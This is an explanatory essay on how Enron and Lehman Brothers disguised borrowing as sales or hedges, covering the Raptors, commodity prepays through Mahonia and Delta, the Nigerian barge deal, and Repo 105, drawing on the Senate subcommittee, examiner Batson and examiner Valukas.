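In August 2001 accountants at Enron and Andersen noticed a separate mistake. When a company issues shares in exchange for a note, which is the buyer's promise to pay, it has not yet received anything for them, so it should subtract the note from shareholders' equity. This leaves equity unchanged. Enron had instead recorded the Raptors' notes as assets and increased its equity by the same amount, $172 million for shares it gave Talon in 2000 and $828 million for the share contracts of March 2001. This overstated its equity by $1 billion. Enron and Andersen at first judged the error immaterial and decided not to restate earlier accounts, but the restatement Enron announced in November included it.

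In September Lay, who had returned as chief executive when Skilling resigned, told Causey to close the Raptors. They had assets of about $2.5 billion and debts of about $3.2 billion. About $2.1 billion of the assets were Enron shares and share contracts. The collars supported their value at $61 to $83 a share, while the market price was $27. Enron also paid LJM2 $35 million for its remaining interest. Fastow apparently negotiated that price for Enron with Kopper, who had bought Fastow's stake in LJM2 that July. The shortfall and this payment produced the October 16 charge of $710 million before tax, or $544 million after tax.

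Most of the $1.2 billion cut in equity announced the same day came from the correction for the notes. The other $200 million was the difference between the shares Enron took back, valued at $2.1 billion, and the notes it cancelled, valued at $1.9 billion.

| Pre-tax earnings, $ million | Reported | Without the Raptors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2000 | 364 | 295 | 69 |
| Fourth quarter 2000 | 286 | −176 | 462 |
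| First quarter 2001 | 536 | 281 | 255 |
| Second quarter 2001 | 530 | 490 | 40 |
| Third quarter 2001, before the charge | −210 | −461 | 251 |
| Total | 1,506 | 429 | 1,077 |

Without the Raptors, Enron would have reported a loss for the last quarter of 2000. Enron had recorded $1,077 million of earnings from the Raptors, but its October 2001 charge reversed only $710 million, leaving $367 million in its accounts. Powers and colleagues thought it might have been more appropriate to reverse the full amount.

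### Which steps broke a rule

The two violations Enron admitted were Swap Sub's lack of equity and the entries for the notes. Powers and colleagues questioned several other steps that Enron and Andersen had found a way to justify.

| Step | Justification at the time | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Swap Sub off the books | Andersen concluded that it met the 3% test | Wrong; Enron restated |
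| Adding the Raptors' notes to equity | Enron had sold shares and received notes | Wrong; Enron removed $1 billion |
| Counting LJM2's $30 million as equity after the payout | The payout was a return on the investment, so the $30 million remained | Apparently not enough equity at risk |
| Counting Talon's shares at full price | Talon could sell them at that price to pay its debts | Doubtful, especially once Enron had added collars |
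| Using the March 2001 repairs to avoid that quarter's loss | The enlarged pool could cover the debts | Repairs should have affected only later periods |
| Recording gains that Enron's own shares paid for | The gains came from swaps with a separate company | Appears to break the bar on counting gains in a company's own stock as income |

The last row involves both the hedge test and the accounting rules. Enron could not have recorded a rise in its own share price as income, but it could put the shares into Talon and record what Talon owed it. Enron did not concede in its November restatement that this was wrong. It consolidated Chewco, JEDI and Swap Sub, but none of the Raptors.

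A month earlier, Vinson & Elkins had looked into the Raptors after Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, warned Lay about them. In its letter of October 15, the law firm wrote that Enron and Andersen both called the accounting creative and aggressive, but that nobody had reason to think it technically inappropriate. Under the heading "Potential Bad Cosmetics," the firm noted that the Raptors might be unable to pay Enron, which raised the question "Who ultimately bears this loss?" Enron announced the charge the next day.

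## Telling a sale from a loan at Enron

The Raptors let Enron report that someone else bore its losses when Enron still bore them. To tell a sale from a loan, a reviewer must likewise work out who bears the losses. Suppose a company hands over an asset worth $10 million and receives $10 million in cash. If the asset falls to $6 million and the buyer bears the $4 million loss, the company has sold it. But if the company has promised to buy the asset back in six months for $10.5 million, the buyer gets that sum whatever happens to the asset. The company has then borrowed $10 million and will pay 5% interest over the six months.

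The company receives the same cash on the first day whether the deal is a sale or a loan, and either contract may be headed "sale". But a seller can record a profit, while a borrower has to record a debt.

### A commodity trade in three legs

In an ordinary prepay, a customer pays now for gas or oil that the supplier will deliver later. The supplier bears price risk because it doesn't yet know what the fuel will cost. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Case History* (2002), Chase Manhattan, which later became part of JP Morgan Chase, arranged Enron's first prepay in 1992. Enron apparently wanted to use some tax credits before they expired. From the mid-1990s, Enron used prepays to raise money, usually near the end of a reporting period.

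The contracts linked Enron, Chase and Mahonia, a company in Jersey that a local law firm had created to assist in Chase's transactions. The last of these deals closed on September 28, 2001, about two months before Enron's bankruptcy, and had three legs:

1. Chase paid Mahonia $350 million. Mahonia promised to pay Chase the market value of 127.9 million units of natural gas on March 26, 2002.
2. Mahonia paid the $350 million to Enron. Enron promised to pay Mahonia the market value of the same quantity of gas on the same day.
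3. Enron and Chase agreed a swap. On that day Enron would pay Chase a fixed $2.7826 a unit, or $356 million, and Chase would pay Enron the market value of the gas.

| Gas price on the payment date | Enron pays Mahonia, which pays Chase ($ million) | Enron pays Chase on the swap, after netting ($ million) | Enron pays in total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 256 | 100 | 356 |
| $3 | 384 | −28 | 356 |
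| $4 | 512 | −156 | 356 |

If *Q* is the quantity of gas, *P* the market price and *F* the fixed price, Enron pays *QP* to Mahonia and *QF* − *QP* to Chase. The total is *QF*, which does not depend on the market price. Enron received $350 million and owed $356 million six months later, an effective annual rate of 3.44%. Chase also took a $1 million fee out of the initial payment, which brings the rate to about 4%.

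Enron was a party to both the contract with Mahonia and the swap with Chase, and the price risks in the two cancel out. A reviewer has to read both to see this, because on its own the Mahonia contract looks like a trade with real price risk and the swap looks like an ordinary hedge.

In most of the earlier deals, Enron delivered actual gas or oil to Mahonia, which passed it to Chase. Chase then sold it on the market, often back to Enron. According to the subcommittee, the prepays included some price risk before 1996.

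Citigroup used a Cayman Islands company, Delta Energy, in the same role as Mahonia. The subcommittee's *Citigroup Case History* (2002) describes an $800 million prepay of November 1999 called Yosemite I. A trust raised the money from institutional investors and lent it to Delta, which paid it to Enron. Enron was to return the $800 million after five years and pay $29 million every six months, an annual rate of 7.25%. The investors, rather than Citigroup, took the risk that Enron would fail to pay. Citigroup also had each of the three parties pay the next a $94 million premium so that each leg would look like a true trading contract, although the premiums cancelled out.

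### Whether the three parties were independent

In *Testimony of Robert Roach*, Roach (2002), who led the subcommittee's investigation, listed four conditions that a prepay had to meet before Enron could record it as a trade. The three parties had to be independent, and their trades had to be unlinked, carry price risk and have a legitimate business reason. He told the senators that the prepays he had examined failed all four.

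Mahonia's independence from Chase mattered because, if the two were really one party, the deal had only two legs and was plainly a loan. Mahonia had £10,000 of capital and no employees, and lawyers from the Jersey firm served as its directors. Chase supplied the money for each deal, reviewed the documents for Mahonia and covered its fees. In 1986, when Chase was arranging the charitable trust that would own such companies, the Jersey firm wrote that the companies would be "controlled by Chase" but, for accounting and other reasons, not wholly owned by it.

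The contracts were also linked. In a December 1997 prepay, Enron consented to an agreement that gave Chase a claim on everything Enron owed Mahonia. If Mahonia defaulted, Chase would take Mahonia's place, and the three-party arrangement would become a loan from Chase to Enron. The Yosemite contracts had clauses that would end them all if one party defaulted.

Arthur Andersen checked Mahonia's independence before the September 2001 deal. It wanted Mahonia to confirm four points in writing, including that Chase neither owned Mahonia nor consolidated it in its accounts. Auditors normally send such letters and receive the replies themselves, so that nobody can alter the wording, but Andersen let Enron do both. In the version it signed, Mahonia confirmed that Chase did not own it, but the wording about consolidation was missing. Andersen had also asked whether Mahonia did business with companies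 other than Enron, but not whether it dealt with any bank other than Chase.

Chase and Enron employees worked together on Mahonia's answer. In a taped call quoted in the subcommittee's *Knowledge and Participation of Financial Institutions in Enron Prepays* (2002), they discussed keeping Chase's name off the fax letterhead and using a separate fax number.

### How much Enron borrowed this way

The subcommittee's *Summary of Enron "Prepays" with J.P. Morgan Chase and Citigroup* (2002) lists $3.7 billion that Enron raised through Chase and $4.9 billion through Citigroup between 1992 and 2001, or $8.6 billion in all. About $4.2 billion of that total was outstanding when Enron filed for bankruptcy. Other banks provided another $1 billion or more. The $8.6 billion overstates how much new money Enron got, because some prepays repaid earlier ones. For example, Citigroup's $675 million Jethro prepay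 refinanced and enlarged its $500 million Truman prepay.

Neal Batson, the lawyer whom the bankruptcy court authorised to examine Enron's SPE deals, put the loans that Enron disguised as prepays at $5 billion, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Examiner says banks knew of Enron schemes*. *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (2003) separately found that about $8.6 billion of debt was missing from Enron's balance sheet at the end of 2000. That figure resembles the Senate total only by coincidence, since it covers six accounting techniques, including prepays, and includes only what Enron owed on a single date.

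Enron recorded its prepay obligations on the balance sheet, but as "price risk management" liabilities, the line for what it owed on its trades. These liabilities totaled about $20 billion in 2000, and Enron did not list the prepays separately. It also reported the cash it received from prepays as cash from operations. A company's cash flow statement separates money that the business generates from money that lenders and shareholders put in. Investors use the operating figure to judge whether reported profits are turning into cash. This was a particular concern at Enron, which recorded the expected profit on a long contract immediately but collected the money over years.

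Roach recalculated Enron's figures for 2000 with about $4 billion of prepays counted as debt:

| Enron in 2000 | As reported | With prepays as debt |
|---|---|---|
| Total debt | about $10 billion | about $14 billion |
| Funds flow from operations | $3.2 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Debt to equity | 69% | 96% |
| Debt to total capital | 40% | 49% |
| Interest coverage | 4.07 | 2.37 |

Batson found that prepays supplied all of Enron's $1.2 billion of operating cash flow in 1999. On its tax returns, Enron treated the same deals as loans so it could deduct the interest.

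Andersen knew what the prepays were for. A 1998 internal Andersen email described Enron as looking for ways to "get cash in the door without accounting for it as debt." Before Enron issued its 1999 accounts, and again before it issued those for 2000, Andersen suggested disclosing the effect of the prepays. Enron's managers refused, and Andersen decided the accounts would not be materially misleading without the disclosure. Batson thought the audit committee should have made that choice, but Andersen did not tell the committee how large the risk was.

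Lay and Skilling also had reason to suspect that the prepays were loans, because Fastow repeatedly showed them charts that included the prepays in Enron's exposure to interest rates. Lay admitted to Batson that a prepay that really was a commodity trade would not have created that exposure.

The banks knew about their own deals with Enron but apparently not the total. In October 2001 Chase learned that Enron had $5 billion of prepays outstanding, far more than the bank had expected. One employee emailed the figure with nine exclamation marks, and the reply was "shutup and delete this email."

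### What the banks said in their defence

In its statement to the subcommittee, JP Morgan Chase (2002) agreed that the prepays were financing but argued that "every financing is not a loan." It said the prepays carried delivery and commodity risks as well as credit risk, and that it had reduced these risks with guarantees, letters of credit and derivatives. The bank also said that a charitable trust owned Mahonia, that Mahonia's directors decided which deals to enter, and that Enron's accounting was a matter for Enron and its auditors. In CNN/Money's *Morgan defends Enron role* (2002), the bank's chief executive, Bill Harrison, denied that it had knowingly helped Enron misrepresent its finances.

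Rick Caplan, a managing director at Citigroup, made a similar case in *Opening Statement of Rick Caplan* (2002). He pointed out that many transactions, such as repos and some leases, have the same economic effect as a loan but different accounting. He said Enron had told Citigroup that Andersen had fully vetted the accounting, and that it seemed reasonable to the bank under the rules of the time. He also said that prepays helped Enron bring in cash to match the trading revenue it had already recorded, and that Enron had hidden nothing, because anyone could see the liability on its balance sheet.

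Caplan was right that accounting does not always follow economic effect. Investors could see a liability, but they could not tell that about a fifth of it was borrowed money. Enron's wish for cash also does not explain why it needed three-way trades, because by Caplan's own account a bank loan would have produced the same total cash flow.

JP Morgan Chase's point about risk is weaker still. The swap cancelled the price risk, so the bank's main remaining risk was that Enron would not pay, which is the risk any lender takes. The bank said it used a separate company in 1992 because it was unsure whether a national bank could legally take delivery of oil. That reason did not apply to the September 2001 deal, which called for no delivery.

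The banks' internal messages are also strong evidence that they understood Enron's aim. A Chase banker wrote in 1998 that Enron loved these deals because "they are able to hide funded debt from their equity analysts". But a bank could know why Enron wanted a deal without knowing that the accounting was wrong. Batson concluded in *Appendix D (Role of Citigroup and its Affiliates)* that there was enough evidence to find that Citigroup had knowingly helped Enron's officers mislead investors. He left it to a court to decide how much the bank had known and whether it could reasonably have relied on what Enron told it about Andersen's approval.

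### The Nigerian barges

Just before the end of a financial year, Enron sold the investment bank Merrill Lynch an interest in power-generating barges moored off Nigeria and recorded a profit. According to the subcommittee's *Fishtail, Bacchus, Sundance, and Slapshot* (2003), Enron had secretly promised to arrange a resale within six months and guaranteed Merrill Lynch a 15% return. The subcommittee concluded that these terms removed all the risk and that the deal did not qualify as a sale.

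The promise was oral, and a central dispute in the later prosecutions was whether Enron had guaranteed to get Merrill Lynch out of the investment or had only agreed to do its best to find another buyer. A guaranteed resale with a 15% return would make the deal a loan for accounting purposes, while a promise only to look for a buyer would make it a sale, because Merrill Lynch would bear any fall in the barges' value.

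The written contract could be identical in both cases, so a lawyer or auditor could not have told them apart from it alone. The reviewer would have had to ask people on both sides what they had agreed, and preferably get the answers in writing. Credit Suisse First Boston tried this in December 2000, when one of its lawyers was worried about a prepay. The bank asked Enron to confirm six points, including that senior management knew of the deal and that Enron was responsible for the accounting. Enron gave its assurances orally but would not put them in writing, and the bank went ahead anyway.

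Enron made unwritten promises in other deals too. It agreed to repay $190 million of a Citigroup prepay before the delivery dates in the contract. Citigroup wrote in an internal 1999 memo that "the paperwork cannot reflect" this agreement, because doing so would change the accounting. The memo shows that Enron's bankers sometimes left terms out of a contract because of their effect on the accounts, though it does not prove what Enron promised Merrill Lynch.

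### What a true sale opinion covers

When a company goes bankrupt, its creditors have a claim on what it owns. If it sold an asset beforehand, the buyer keeps the asset. But if a court decides that the sale was really a loan secured on the asset, the asset still belongs to the bankrupt company, and the court can stop the lender from seizing it. In a true sale opinion, a lawyer predicts whether a court would treat the transaction as a sale or a loan.

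In the opinion letter, the lawyer describes the transaction and lists the documents reviewed. The lawyer then states assumptions, typically that the documents contain the whole agreement, that the price is fair and that the client's statements of fact are true. After discussing the case law, the lawyer concludes that a court would treat the transfer as a sale. The letter usually covers only the law of the jurisdictions it names, as Linklaters' letter for Lehman did. If the buyer is an SPE, lawyers often add a second opinion that a court would not merge it with the seller.

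Accountants need the opinion because SFAS 140 lets a company record a transfer of financial assets as a sale only if it gives up control of them. The assets must be legally isolated, which means that the seller and its creditors cannot reach them, even in bankruptcy. The buyer must also be free to pledge or resell the assets, and the seller must not keep effective control, for instance through certain agreements to buy them back. Auditors can check a contract for a buyback clause themselves, but legal isolation depends on bankruptcy law, so they ask a lawyer.

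If the seller has secretly guaranteed the buyer's money, a lawyer's opinion that assumes there are no side agreements may be useless for the actual deal, even if it is correct about the deal it describes.

### Opinions on part of a deal

Batson examined a large group of deals he called FAS 140 transactions, although the earlier ones fell under a similar previous standard, SFAS 125. Enron moved an asset that was hard to sell to an SPE, which raised nearly all of the price from a bank. ABA Journal's *Enron Lawyers in the Hot Seat* explains that Enron kept control of the asset and took on liability for the debt. Enron often took on this liability through a total return swap, which required it to make up any shortfall. Courts treat such promises as evidence against a sale, so it was hard for lawyers to give a full true sale opinion.

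Vinson & Elkins sometimes wrote a "true issuance" opinion instead, which addressed whether an entity had genuinely issued an interest in itself to an investor. Suppose a company transfers a power plant investment to entity A, and A issues an interest to entity B in return for $100 million that B has mostly borrowed. A lawyer may be confident that B owns its interest in A, but that does not establish whether the company's creditors could still reach the investment. An auditor who needs to know whether the asset is isolated therefore has an opinion on the issuance to B but not on the transfer to A.

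Andersen required legal opinions before it would approve the accounting. Batson found evidence that Vinson & Elkins knew that its true issuance opinions did not address the critical issues under SFAS 140, that Andersen was relying on the opinions, and that the deals mattered to Enron's earnings.

Andrews & Kurth, a Houston law firm, worked on 28 of these deals between November 1998 and October 2001 and gave at least 24 opinions. Enron later unwound 15 of them by repaying the financing early. In December 1999 the firm asked Enron whether repaying and reselling an asset within about two months would endanger the sale treatment, and whether it mattered if Enron already intended to do so at closing. Batson found no evidence that the firm received an answer. In May 2001 the firm revised an Enron memo stating that early repayment was always the planned exit. The memo added that this plan was not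 in the deal documents and "cannot be for financial accounting and legal opinion purposes".

After Enron went bankrupt, Batson examined the claim that these assets were out of its creditors' reach. He concluded that many of the SPE deals he reviewed were open to challenge, to varying degrees, as false sales or on the ground that the SPE should be merged with Enron. Successful challenges would bring assets worth an estimated $1.7 billion to $2.1 billion back to the bankrupt companies.

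### Three deals that made one loan

In December 2000 Enron moved its new business of trading pulp and paper contracts into a joint venture called Fishtail. LJM2 held half the votes through an affiliate. Under Andersen's guidelines, Enron could leave such a venture out of its accounts if the smaller investor contributed at least 20% of the capital and had at least 3% at risk.

In a second deal, called Bacchus, an SPE bought Enron's interest in Fishtail for $200 million. Citigroup lent the SPE $194 million and put in the other $6 million as equity, exactly 3% of the price. Enron guaranteed the loan with a total return swap and gave Citigroup oral support for the equity, so Citigroup's only risk was that Enron would be unable to pay. Enron recorded the deal as a sale and added $112 million to its income for 2000.

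Six months later Enron put its forest products assets into a partnership named Sundance, and Citigroup got its $200 million back through this deal. The Senate subcommittee called the three transactions, taken together, a disguised six-month loan. Senior Citigroup officials had objected to the bank's part in one of the transactions because the accounting was "aggressive" and publicity could hurt the bank.

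Sundance also included a smaller sale. Just before the Sundance deal closed, Citigroup paid $20 million for a 0.01% interest in one of the assets and immediately contributed that interest to the partnership. Enron recorded a $20 million gain. Vinson & Elkins gave a true sale opinion on this step. Batson wrote that the firm knew the step had no valid business purpose and that a true sale opinion required one.

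### What the lawyers said in their defence

Both law firms rejected Batson's criticism. John Villa, who represented Vinson & Elkins, told the ABA Journal that Batson had not concluded that anyone committed malpractice. Villa said Batson had only identified claims with enough evidence to go to a jury, and had ignored evidence on the other side. Villa was right about the legal standard, since Batson found only that a court could hold the firms liable. Paul Coggins, for Andrews & Kurth, called the firm's work "exceptional" and the criticisms unfounded. According to Batson, the lawyers could argue that they had not known of any wrongdoing by Enron's officers, or that the officers' misconduct should reduce or bar Enron's claims against the lawyers.

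Andersen's accountants also offered a partial defence, telling Batson they had not known about side agreements that guaranteed the supposedly risky equity in some SPEs and would not have approved the accounting if they had. Batson accepted that Enron's officers had deceived them, but thought a court could find that Andersen had overlooked obvious risks and should have designed its audit to look for such agreements.

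Robert Rasmussen, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told the ABA Journal that lawyers tend to assume a deal is all right because the accountants have approved it, while the accountants assume the same because the lawyers have. Andrews & Kurth's unanswered question fits this pattern. The firm seems to have thought that accountants should judge the effect of an early repayment. Batson considered it a question of law, which Andersen was relying on the lawyers to answer.

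## Telling a sale from a loan at Lehman: Repo 105

At Enron, the promise that made a sale a loan was often unwritten, so a reviewer who read only the contract could miss it. Every Repo 105 contract, however, required Lehman to buy the securities back, usually after seven to ten days. Lehman's accountants still recorded the transfer as a sale, relying on a larger haircut and a letter from an English law firm.

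Apart from its larger haircut, a Repo 105 deal worked like an ordinary repo. Valukas found that Lehman used the same contract and kinds of securities for both, and dealt with largely the same banks. In both, Lehman kept receiving the income from the securities and paid interest on the cash. For $100 of cash, it typically handed over about $102 of safe bonds in an ordinary repo and at least $105 in Repo 105. The version for shares, Repo 108, was supposed to require $108, but Lehman's global financial controller, Ed Grieb, accepted $107.

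### The two sets of entries

Suppose Lehman raises $100 and then uses the cash to repay other debts. The table shows the total change in its accounts after each step, leaving out interest.

| Change since the start ($) | Ordinary repo: cash arrives | Ordinary repo: other debts repaid | Repo 105: cash arrives | Repo 105: other debts repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities | 0 | 0 | −105 | −105 |
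| Cash | +100 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| Derivative | 0 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| **Total assets** | **+100** | **0** | **0** | **−100** |
| Repo debt | +100 | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| Other debts | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| **Total liabilities** | **+100** | **0** | **0** | **−100** |

In the ordinary repo, repaying other debts only replaces one debt with another. In Repo 105, Lehman has no repo debt to record.

The $5 comes from the promise to buy the bonds back. Once Lehman had treated the transfer as a sale, its accountants recorded the promise as a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Lehman would pay $100 for bonds worth $105, so the contract was worth $5 to Lehman. Lehman had to pay the $100 within days, but its balance sheet showed that obligation only as a $5 asset. For the first quarter of 2008, these derivatives had a total value of $4.8 billion.

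Lehman exchanged $105 of bonds for $100 of cash and a contract worth $5, which left its leverage unchanged. A reviewer who looked only at this exchange would have found no effect on the ratio investors were watching. Leverage fell when Lehman used the cash to repay other debts, often ordinary repos.

Valukas illustrated this with a simplified Lehman that had $800 billion of assets and $27 billion of equity. He calculated net assets by subtracting the $350 billion that the firm had lent against securities. Each transaction below is for $50 billion, and the ratios follow from his balance sheets.

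| | Total assets ($ billion) | Assets ÷ equity | Net assets ÷ equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 800 | 29.6 | 16.7 |
| Ordinary repo, cash still held | 850 | 31.5 | 18.5 |
| Ordinary repo, other debts repaid | 800 | 29.6 | 16.7 |
| Repo 105, cash still held | 800 | 29.6 | 16.7 |
| Repo 105, other debts repaid | 750 | 27.8 | 14.8 |

Lehman did take the second step. At the three quarter-ends from November 2007 to May 2008, it reported only $6.5 billion to $7.6 billion of cash, far less than Repo 105 had brought in, and its ordinary repo balances dropped sharply.

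Lehman's computer systems recorded every repo as a loan, so staff had to change the entries by hand to record a Repo 105 deal as a sale.

### Why a larger haircut changed the classification

The lawyers' letter addressed SFAS 140's requirement of legal isolation. Lehman also had to show that it had not kept effective control of the securities, but its agreement to buy them back would seem to mean that it had.

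But the Financial Accounting Standards Board had qualified this condition. A buyback agreement preserved the seller's control only if the seller was assured of getting the securities back even if the buyer defaulted. To have that assurance, the seller had to hold enough of the buyer's cash to pay "substantially all" of the cost of buying identical securities.

Suppose a seller transfers $100 million of bonds and the buyer goes bankrupt before returning them. With the haircut of an ordinary repo, the seller has about $98 million in cash and can replace nearly all the bonds. With a Repo 105 haircut, the seller has about $95.2 million. Lehman's accountants reasoned that $95.2 million was not substantially all of the cost of replacing the bonds, so Lehman had given up control of them.

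The board wrote that a repo typically fell clearly within the guideline, meaning that the seller kept control, if the seller held cash worth as much as 98% of the securities' value. It believed that other arrangements typically fell "well outside" the guideline, but it gave no exact cut-off and said that applying the test took judgement. Lehman set its own cut-off at $105 of bonds, or $107 of shares, for each $100 of cash, so adding $3 of bonds to a typical repo was enough for Lehman to count it as a sale instead of a loan.

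The test, which the board dropped in 2011, covered the risk that the buyer would fail to return the securities. It did not measure how likely the seller was to buy them back, and a larger haircut makes that more likely. If Lehman had not bought back its bonds, it would have lost $2 for every $100 borrowed in an ordinary repo and at least $5 in Repo 105. The larger haircut also protected the lender better, since the lender held more collateral for the same loan.

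The banks had not usually asked for this extra protection. John Feraca, who ran Lehman's repo desk, told Valukas that Lehman offered it to get the securities off the balance sheet. Lehman was deliberately accepting less cash for its bonds, while a genuine seller would want the highest price it could get.

The board noted in the standard that sale treatment of repos was unusual. John Coghlan, a former Lehman executive, recalled that the firm had adopted Repo 105 after learning that competitors were doing something similar. By December 2007 several of his colleagues believed that Lehman was the last large investment bank still using such transactions. Valukas did not check whether the other banks had ever used them.

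### What the English lawyers decided

Lehman first obtained its legal opinion in May 2001 and had it updated in 2004 and 2006. The last version, Linklaters' *Repurchase Transactions under a Global Master Repurchase Agreement* (2006), is a nine-page letter to Lehman Brothers International (Europe), Lehman's London subsidiary. The lawyers considered whether an English court would treat a transfer under the standard repo contract as a sale or as a charge, which is a lender's security over property the borrower still owns. They read only the standard contract.

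They concluded that it was a sale, mainly because the repo contract required the buyer to return only equivalent securities, such as bonds of the same issue and amount. The buyer could sell the bonds it had received and buy others later, so the seller had no remaining claim to the original bonds. A borrower who grants a charge, by contrast, keeps an interest in the property and can demand that same property back after repaying the loan.

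Linklaters then checked whether other terms undermined this conclusion. The buyer had to pay the seller an amount equal to any interest on the bonds, but did not have to hold the actual interest payments in trust for the seller. If the securities were shares, the seller could tell the buyer how to vote them, but only if the buyer still had them. Neither term gave the seller an ownership interest.

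The opinion also depended on the assumption that the securities were liquid, meaning easy to buy and sell. If someone promises to deliver a rare asset, an English court may order them to hand it over, because money would not be an adequate substitute. The law then treats the person entitled to the asset as already owning it. If bonds were very illiquid, the buyer's promise to return equivalent ones might therefore give ownership back to the seller. If they were easily traded, the seller could buy replacements with money, so a court would not usually order the buyer to deliver them.

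Lehman's policy also required liquid securities, and the firm mostly followed it. Securities other than government and similar bonds made up 16% of its Repo 105 volume in November 2007, 11% in February 2008 and 9% in May, not counting deals in shares. In August 2007 staff looked into using mortgage assets but could not find banks willing to take the less liquid ones.

The lawyers' reasoning did not depend on the size of the haircut. On their analysis, an ordinary repo under the same contract would also be a sale under English law, yet Lehman recorded ordinary repos as loans. The letter could therefore support only the claim that the securities were legally isolated. Lehman's accountants had to decide whether the haircut was large enough for Lehman to have given up effective control.

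Linklaters did not mention SFAS 140 or any other US accounting rule in its opinion. It allowed Lehman to give its auditors a copy "for the purpose of preparing the firm's balance sheets", so it knew that accountants would use the opinion. Linklaters also assumed that the contract reflected the parties' real agreement. That assumption appears to have been correct, since Lehman and the banks did intend to return the cash and the securities.

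Linklaters replied in The Independent's *London link to $50bn Lehman cover-up* that the examiner had never contacted the firm, criticised its opinions or suggested that they were wrong. ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says* also reported no suggestion that the firm had acted in conflict with UK law. The reply is a reasonable defence of the letter, but it does not settle whether Lehman could rely on the letter for bonds owned by its American companies.

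### How American securities reached London

Lehman's accounting policy acknowledged that the firm "generally cannot obtain a true sale opinion under U.S. law", so its New York companies sent their bonds through London:

1. The New York company transferred $105 of bonds to the London subsidiary through an internal repo with no haircut.
2. The London subsidiary transferred the bonds to an outside bank for $100 in cash.
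3. Lehman's parent company gave London another $5, and London paid New York $105.
4. The New York company used the cash, most likely to repay short-term debts.

When the deal ended, London bought the bonds back and returned them to New York. Lehman's public accounts combined all its companies, so the internal transfers cancelled out and only the deal with the outside bank affected the published figures.

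Every Friday an analyst in New York emailed the London desk a list of bonds, hoping it could find banks to take them. The process sometimes went wrong, as in March 2008, when Lehman failed to deliver $3 billion of bonds to the Swiss bank UBS on time. A finance controller blamed the time difference, which could leave bonds in the wrong account when London made a trade.

The London route left a legal question open. Linklaters had assumed that the seller owned the securities and that no foreign law would affect its opinion. It also warned that English law might not decide whether ownership had passed, because for securities held in an account, that could depend on the law of the country where the account was. If New York's internal repo with London was only a loan under American law, the London subsidiary may not have owned the bonds it was selling. The internal transfer therefore raised much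 the same question that Lehman had failed to get an American legal opinion on.

Feraca could not recall anyone at Lehman analysing whether the internal transfers complied with the firm's policy. He said middle managers did not care about the difference between English and American law. Grieb knew that Lehman had no American legal opinion and that it was sending American bonds to London. He told Valukas, "It never raised a concern because I never linked the issues in my head."

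At least one accountant refused to extend the method. In April 2008, staff in Asia asked whether they could send Australian securities through London in the same way. Marie Stewart, the global head of accounting policy, replied, "We will not approve it even if it technically works," and promised to explain after her holiday. A trader who wanted the extra capacity complained that her answer was unacceptable when the balance sheet was so tight.

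London staff were also responsible for making sure the entries followed US accounting rules. According to Stewart, the parent company did not check the entries again when it combined the accounts.

### How far net leverage fell

| Quarter-end | Repo 105 ($ billion) | Part from US companies ($ billion) | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without Repo 105 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
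| November 2007 | 38.6 | 8.3 | 16.1 | 17.8 | 1.7 |
| February 2008 | 49.1 | 14.9 | 15.4 | 17.3 | 1.9 |
| May 2008 | 50.38 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 1.8 |

Net leverage is net assets, *N*, divided by tangible equity, *E*. Repo 105 reduced net assets by *R* and left equity unchanged. Without Repo 105, the ratio would have been (*N* + *R*)/*E*, so the transactions lowered net leverage by *R*/*E*.

The May 2008 row can be rebuilt from this. If $50.38 billion lowered the ratio by 1.8, tangible equity was about $28 billion. Reported net assets were then about 12.1 × $28 billion, or $339 billion. Adding back the Repo 105 securities gives $389 billion, and dividing by $28 billion gives 13.9. Because the published ratios are rounded, equity could have been from about $26.5 billion to $29.6 billion. The calculation explains the row but does not independently confirm it, because the equity figure is derived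 from the difference between the two ratios. In an internal email of December 2007, a member of Lehman's balance sheet group wrote that net leverage would have been 18.0 without Repo 105 instead of 16.3. This offers some confirmation for the November row, which also shows a difference of 1.7.

Based on the estimates for May, Lehman could have reached a net leverage ratio of 12.1 without Repo 105 by repaying debt, either with the proceeds from selling about $50 billion more of its assets or with about $4 billion of new equity. Fuld, the chief executive, told Valukas that he preferred to sell assets because raising equity had "a perception issue".

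Repo 105 made Lehman's leverage look lower at each date, but nearly all of the reported fall between November and May was real. Reported net leverage fell by 4.0 over those six months, and it would have fallen by 3.9 without Repo 105.

### Whether Lehman used Repo 105 to raise money

Coghlan and Mark Gavin, who worked on the London financing desk, told Valukas that Repo 105 provided short-term funding as well as reducing the balance sheet. Lehman did receive cash it could use. But both men acknowledged that an ordinary repo would have been cheaper, and Lehman could have done one with the same bonds and banks, so a need for cash does not explain why it chose Repo 105. Joseph Gentile, a former finance executive in the bond division, said Repo 105 had no purpose except to reduce the balance sheet. Valukas found few documents, if any, that described another purpose.

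Part of the extra cost came from the haircut. On $50 billion of borrowing, an extra $3 of bonds for every $100 comes to $1.5 billion of securities, which Lehman had to fund with equity or more expensive long-term debt. By late 2007 banks often demanded haircuts of 6.5% or more.

The interest rate also tended to be higher, which is odd for a loan with more collateral behind it. Only a few banks would take the deals, mainly Mizuho, Barclays, UBS, Mitsubishi and KBC, and they seem to have known Lehman's reason for doing them. A Lehman finance controller wrote in January 2008 that "everyone knows 105 is an off balance sheet mechanism" and that the banks were looking for "ridiculous levels". Valukas thought the banks were probably taking advantage of Lehman's desperation.

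He could not measure the difference in interest precisely, and it may have been small. Kaushik Amin, who ran the division's liquid markets group, called the additional cost of Repo 105 negligible. An extra 0.05 percentage points on $50 billion for a week comes to about $490,000. Even a small extra cost is evidence of purpose, because Lehman had no reason to pay more for the same cash. Repo 105 was also cheap compared with selling mortgage assets at a loss, and the internal paper of February 2007 that argued for using more of it called it a "low cost way" to offset the effect of market conditions on leverage. In February 2008, a day before the quarter ended, Amin wrote "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it" when he asked a colleague to remove another $2 billion from the balance sheet through Repo 105 or real sales.

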